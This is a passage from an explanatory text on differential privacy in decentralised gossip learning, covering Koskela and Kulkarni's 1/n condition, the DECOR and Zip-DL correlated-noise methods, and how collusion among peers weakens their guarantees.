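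Performance depends on how the noise is correlated. An earlier scheme, AntiPGD, subtracts each step's noise in full at the next step. In the main test, its loss never fell below 6, which was far worse than with independent noise. MAFALDA-SGD also had the highest accuracy of the private methods at every privacy budget in a test on handwritten characters, where each peer held the writing of ten people.

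As with a server's correlated noise, the gain depends on protecting single records that take part at intervals, not a peer's whole dataset.

### When gossip matches a trusted server

Koskela and Kulkarni looked for a condition under which plain gossip with independent noise is as private as central averaging. Their observer reads peer i's model in every round and tries to learn about another peer, j. With central averaging of n noisy models, the squared privacy loss after T rounds would be T/n times that of one local release.

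A record's contribution can push a weight in the same direction every round or change direction over time. Let θ be the frequency of this pattern, from 0 for a constant push to π for one that changes sign every round. For each frequency, Koskela and Kulkarni calculate h_ij(θ), the share of the squared local loss that reaches the observer per round. They compare how strongly j's contribution appears in i's model at that frequency with how strongly everyone's noise appears there. For a constant push, h_ij(0) is always 1/n.

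The condition is that h_ij(θ) ≤ 1/n at every frequency, so no alternating pattern leaks more than a constant one. If it holds, the total squared loss differs from the central value of T/n by at most an amount that doesn't grow with T. If it fails, the loss per round may be higher, up to the largest value of h_ij.

They tested the condition on random graphs of 50 peers, drawing 200 graphs for each connection probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The condition failed for some pairs of peers on sparse graphs, but for none of the sampled pairs on well-connected graphs. On large rings, it fails for all pairs separated by less than about 16.6% of the ring. On a ring of 100 peers, it fails between each peer and the 16 nearest on either side.

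The 1/n condition assumes an observer who reads a single model per round, as an eavesdropper on one device's outgoing messages would, but a real peer receives a separate message from each neighbour. On a complete graph with equal weights, the condition holds for every pair because the average of everyone's noise dominates the observed model. Yet every peer on that graph receives every other peer's noisy model directly, so averaging gives no protection against other peers beyond the local guarantee. The method can still calculate bounds for observers who see several models.

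A second limitation is that, during training, the analysis counts only North's own contribution. If East computes its gradient at a model that the observer hasn't seen, a change in North's data also changes East's gradient. Koskela and Kulkarni state that their formal guarantee requires contributions to depend only on the data and on what the observer has seen, and that ordinary decentralised training doesn't meet this requirement. They say the same of the adaptive guarantee of Bellet and colleagues. The table for the four hospitals also assumes that the requirement is met. Local accounting avoids the problem because its attacker sees every model.

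With noise calibrated by their method, 50 peers trained a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits. At ε = 2, training on even a sparse random graph was essentially as accurate as central training, but at ε = 0.3 it did not reach that accuracy. Their numerical bounds were tighter than those of Bellet and colleagues, particularly on graphs where information spreads slowly.

### Noise that neighbours cancel

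Peers can get closer to the accuracy possible with a trusted server, while still protecting against someone who reads every message, if neighbours share secret noise. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for training, in a method called DECOR. As with the masks in secure aggregation, one neighbour in each pair adds the shared noise and the other subtracts it. Each pair exchanges a secret random seed once, over an encrypted channel, and uses it to generate fresh noise in every round. Each peer also adds a small amount of independent noise, which does not cancel.

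The shared noise hides the individual messages but cancels out in the mean of all models, leaving only the independent noise to protect it. Suppose that, on the ring of four hospitals, the noise each pair shares has ten times the variance of each hospital's independent noise. The table compares schemes that, in one round, give North the same protection as independent noise of variance σ².

| Scheme | Noise variance in each message | Noise variance in the mean |
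|---|---|---|
| Independent noise only | σ² | 0.25σ² |
| DECOR, against an eavesdropper | 5.9σ² | 0.07σ² |
| DECOR, against one curious hospital | 8.1σ² | 0.10σ² |
| Trusted server | 0 | 0.06σ² |

On a sparse graph, one gossip step removes only part of the shared noise. Allouah and colleagues prove that the remaining shared noise slows training, but its effect vanishes faster than that of the independent noise as training continues. For smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, DECOR matches the best possible central error, up to constants, on any connected graph. Muffliato's comparable result requires a well-connected graph.

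In experiments with 16 peers, DECOR on a ring came within one percentage point of central training on handwritten digits, while local noise was almost ten points worse at the smallest budget. These tests covered protection against an eavesdropper who knew none of the secrets, but not against curious peers.

A curious peer knows the noise it shares with its neighbours, so DECOR requires a graph that stays connected when any one peer is removed. If the peers form a line, for example, the peer at each end has only one neighbour, and that neighbour can subtract all of the end peer's shared noise.

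Collusion has the same effect. If East and West pool their secrets, they can remove all the shared noise from North's messages. This leaves only North's independent noise, which has a variance of 0.28σ² in the eavesdropper setting, and μ is 1.9 times its intended value. In a large network the independent noise is much smaller, so μ could rise by a factor of about √n. Allouah and colleagues extend the guarantee to colluding groups, even those that make up a constant fraction of the peers. This guarantee requires the honest peers to remain connected to one another and the noise to be set for the largest colluding group expected. If everyone else may collude, the guarantee is no better than local privacy.

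*Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2024) presents Zip-DL, which needs no shared secrets. Each peer sends a differently noised copy of its model to each neighbour and keeps another for itself. It chooses the noise so that its weighted sum over all these copies is zero. North, for example, draws three noise vectors, for East, West and itself, and subtracts their mean from each. One round of averaging per gradient step is enough, and the noise never directly enters the mean of all the models.

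Colluding neighbours can exploit the cancellation. If East and West average the two copies they received from North, the noise variance falls to a quarter, compared with a half if the noise were independent. With six colluding neighbours, it falls to 1/36. Some noise always remains because North keeps one copy. An eavesdropper on all of North's links can average the copies in the same way.

Zip-DL's formal guarantee is pairwise and extends to colluding peers, but it rests on a strong assumption about training. Biswas and colleagues assume that if a model contains Gaussian noise, its gradient also contains Gaussian noise, with L times the variance, where L limits how fast the gradient changes. This assumption overstates the protection wherever the loss curves less than L allows. For a quadratic loss with curvature 0.1 and L = 1, the noise in the gradient has only a hundredth of the assumed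 variance.

Their experiments measure privacy by the success of attacks and don't report ε. With 128 peers and CIFAR-10 images, one noise setting made an attacker 52 percentage points less successful at identifying whose data had produced a model, and lowered accuracy by four points. Muffliato needed 10.5 times as much communication to reach 50% accuracy at comparable attack success, mainly because it used ten averaging rounds for each gradient step.
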